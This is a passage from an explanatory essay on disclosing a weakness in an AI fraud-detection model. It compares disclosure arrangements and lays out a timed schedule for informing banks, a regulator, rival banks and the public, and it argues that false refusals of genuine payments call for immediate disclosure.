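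The organiser also has to decide whether the developer may change the program after handing over the games. A ban on changes keeps the games relevant, but it prevents the developer from trying to repair a fault between rounds, as a human player would. A reasonable compromise is to allow changes if the organiser records them and tells the opponent that the program has changed.

Ten games would probably not reveal a rare weakness. If the result is supposed to show that a machine has surpassed human players, the opponent should also have time to play practice games against it.

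Neutral organisers already run contests between programs. At the Top Chess Engine Championship, an online tournament, the organisers run every program on their own computers and publish the games with the programs' evaluations of each position.

### A disclosure schedule for the fraud company

None of these arrangements does well on all three questions, so the fraud company would have to combine several.

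| Arrangement | Does it stop adversaries from preparing? | Can outsiders check the claim? | Who can block publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated disclosure with a deadline | Until publication, unless they rediscover it | Yes, after publication | Nobody, once the deadline passes |
| Sharing among developers | Mostly | No | The developers |
| Deposit | Yes, unless it leaks | Only the recipient can | Whoever controls the release |
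| Rate and kind only | Partly | Only with their own test | The developer, unless outsiders measured the rate |
| Delayed logs | Until release | Yes, but late | The developer, unless someone else has a copy |
| Fingerprint | Yes | Only that the list is unchanged | The developer, by never revealing the file |
| Neutral contest | No, both sides prepare | Yes | The organiser |

The company found the small-payment gap itself, so no outside researcher can hold it to a deadline. It could create one by giving the regulator its failure data and agreeing to a publication date that it can't change alone. The schedule below assumes the engineers expect a fix within three months. "Rival banks" are banks that use another company's fraud model.

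| When | Banks using the model | Regulator | Rival banks | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 2 days | The kind of payment, the miss rate and a suggested cap, in confidence | The same, plus the logs and a publication date | Nothing | A fingerprint of the failure list, and a correction to the headline score |
| Day 14 | A precise blocking rule | A list of banks that have set a cap | The kind of payment, in confidence | Nothing new |
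| When the fix is ready | The fix and a way to test it | An outside tester's results | A method for testing their own models | Nothing new |
| 30 days after the fix, or on day 90 if there is none | The public report | The public report and any remaining faults | The public report | The kind, the miss rate, known losses and who checked the fix |
| A year after the fix | The old logs | A retest of the current model | The old logs | Triggers that no longer work |

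The banks hear first because they can limit the damage. The company should also stop advertising the figure of 95 in 100 without qualification. It can say that the score depends heavily on a bank's mix of payments, without mentioning small payments. Cardholders don't need the details at this stage, but their banks should refund stolen money and contact anyone whose account shows the pattern.

Rival banks wait two weeks so that the company's own customers can set their caps before more people know. They then need to know which kind of payment the model misses, because their own models may miss it too. They can test for this without the company's miss rate, a figure that a rival vendor could use in its advertising. FS-ISAC, through which financial firms exchange warnings about threats, would be a suitable channel. The US government's Gold Eagle clearinghouse also connects AI companies with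 banks, but Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes it as covering software flaws that AI tools discover, so a fraud model's missed payments would probably fall outside it.

If the company warns 40 banks and each has a 1% chance of leaking the warning, the chance of at least one leak is about 33% (1 − 0.99^40). The company should therefore press the banks to set their caps within days. If thieves start exploiting the gap, the company should warn the public immediately, because secrecy would then mainly keep people who haven't yet been robbed from learning of the risk.

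If there is no fix by day 90, the company should still publish the kind of weakness and its rate, but not the exact triggers. The regulator could allow one short extension if it announces the extension, but it needn't name the affected product until the extension ends.

### If no attacker is involved

If the model instead caught the thieves' small payments but also refused 30 in every 100 genuine ones, people who buy food or top up an electricity meter a few pounds at a time would find that their cards didn't work. Thieves would gain nothing from these refusals, so the main reason for waiting would be gone.

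The company should tell the banks, the regulator, rival banks and the public on the same day, as soon as it confirms the fault. Cardholders need to know what kind of payment may fail and whom to call. The banks could use another check to approve such payments, and rival banks could look for the same fault in their own models. The company could give scientists the failed examples after removing personal details.

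Waiting 90 days would harm cardholders. If the model wrongly refused 2,000 payments a day and a warning would let people avoid half of those refusals, the delay would lead to 90,000 avoidable refusals. The company might lose customers by disclosing the weakness, but staying silent would leave cardholders to deal with the refused payments.

The developer of a model that blocks suspicious card payments would have a reason to withhold the exact thresholds at which it blocks a card, because thieves could use them to stay just below the limit. The developer can still disclose that the model refuses 30 in 100 genuine small payments, which is what a customer at a till needs to know.
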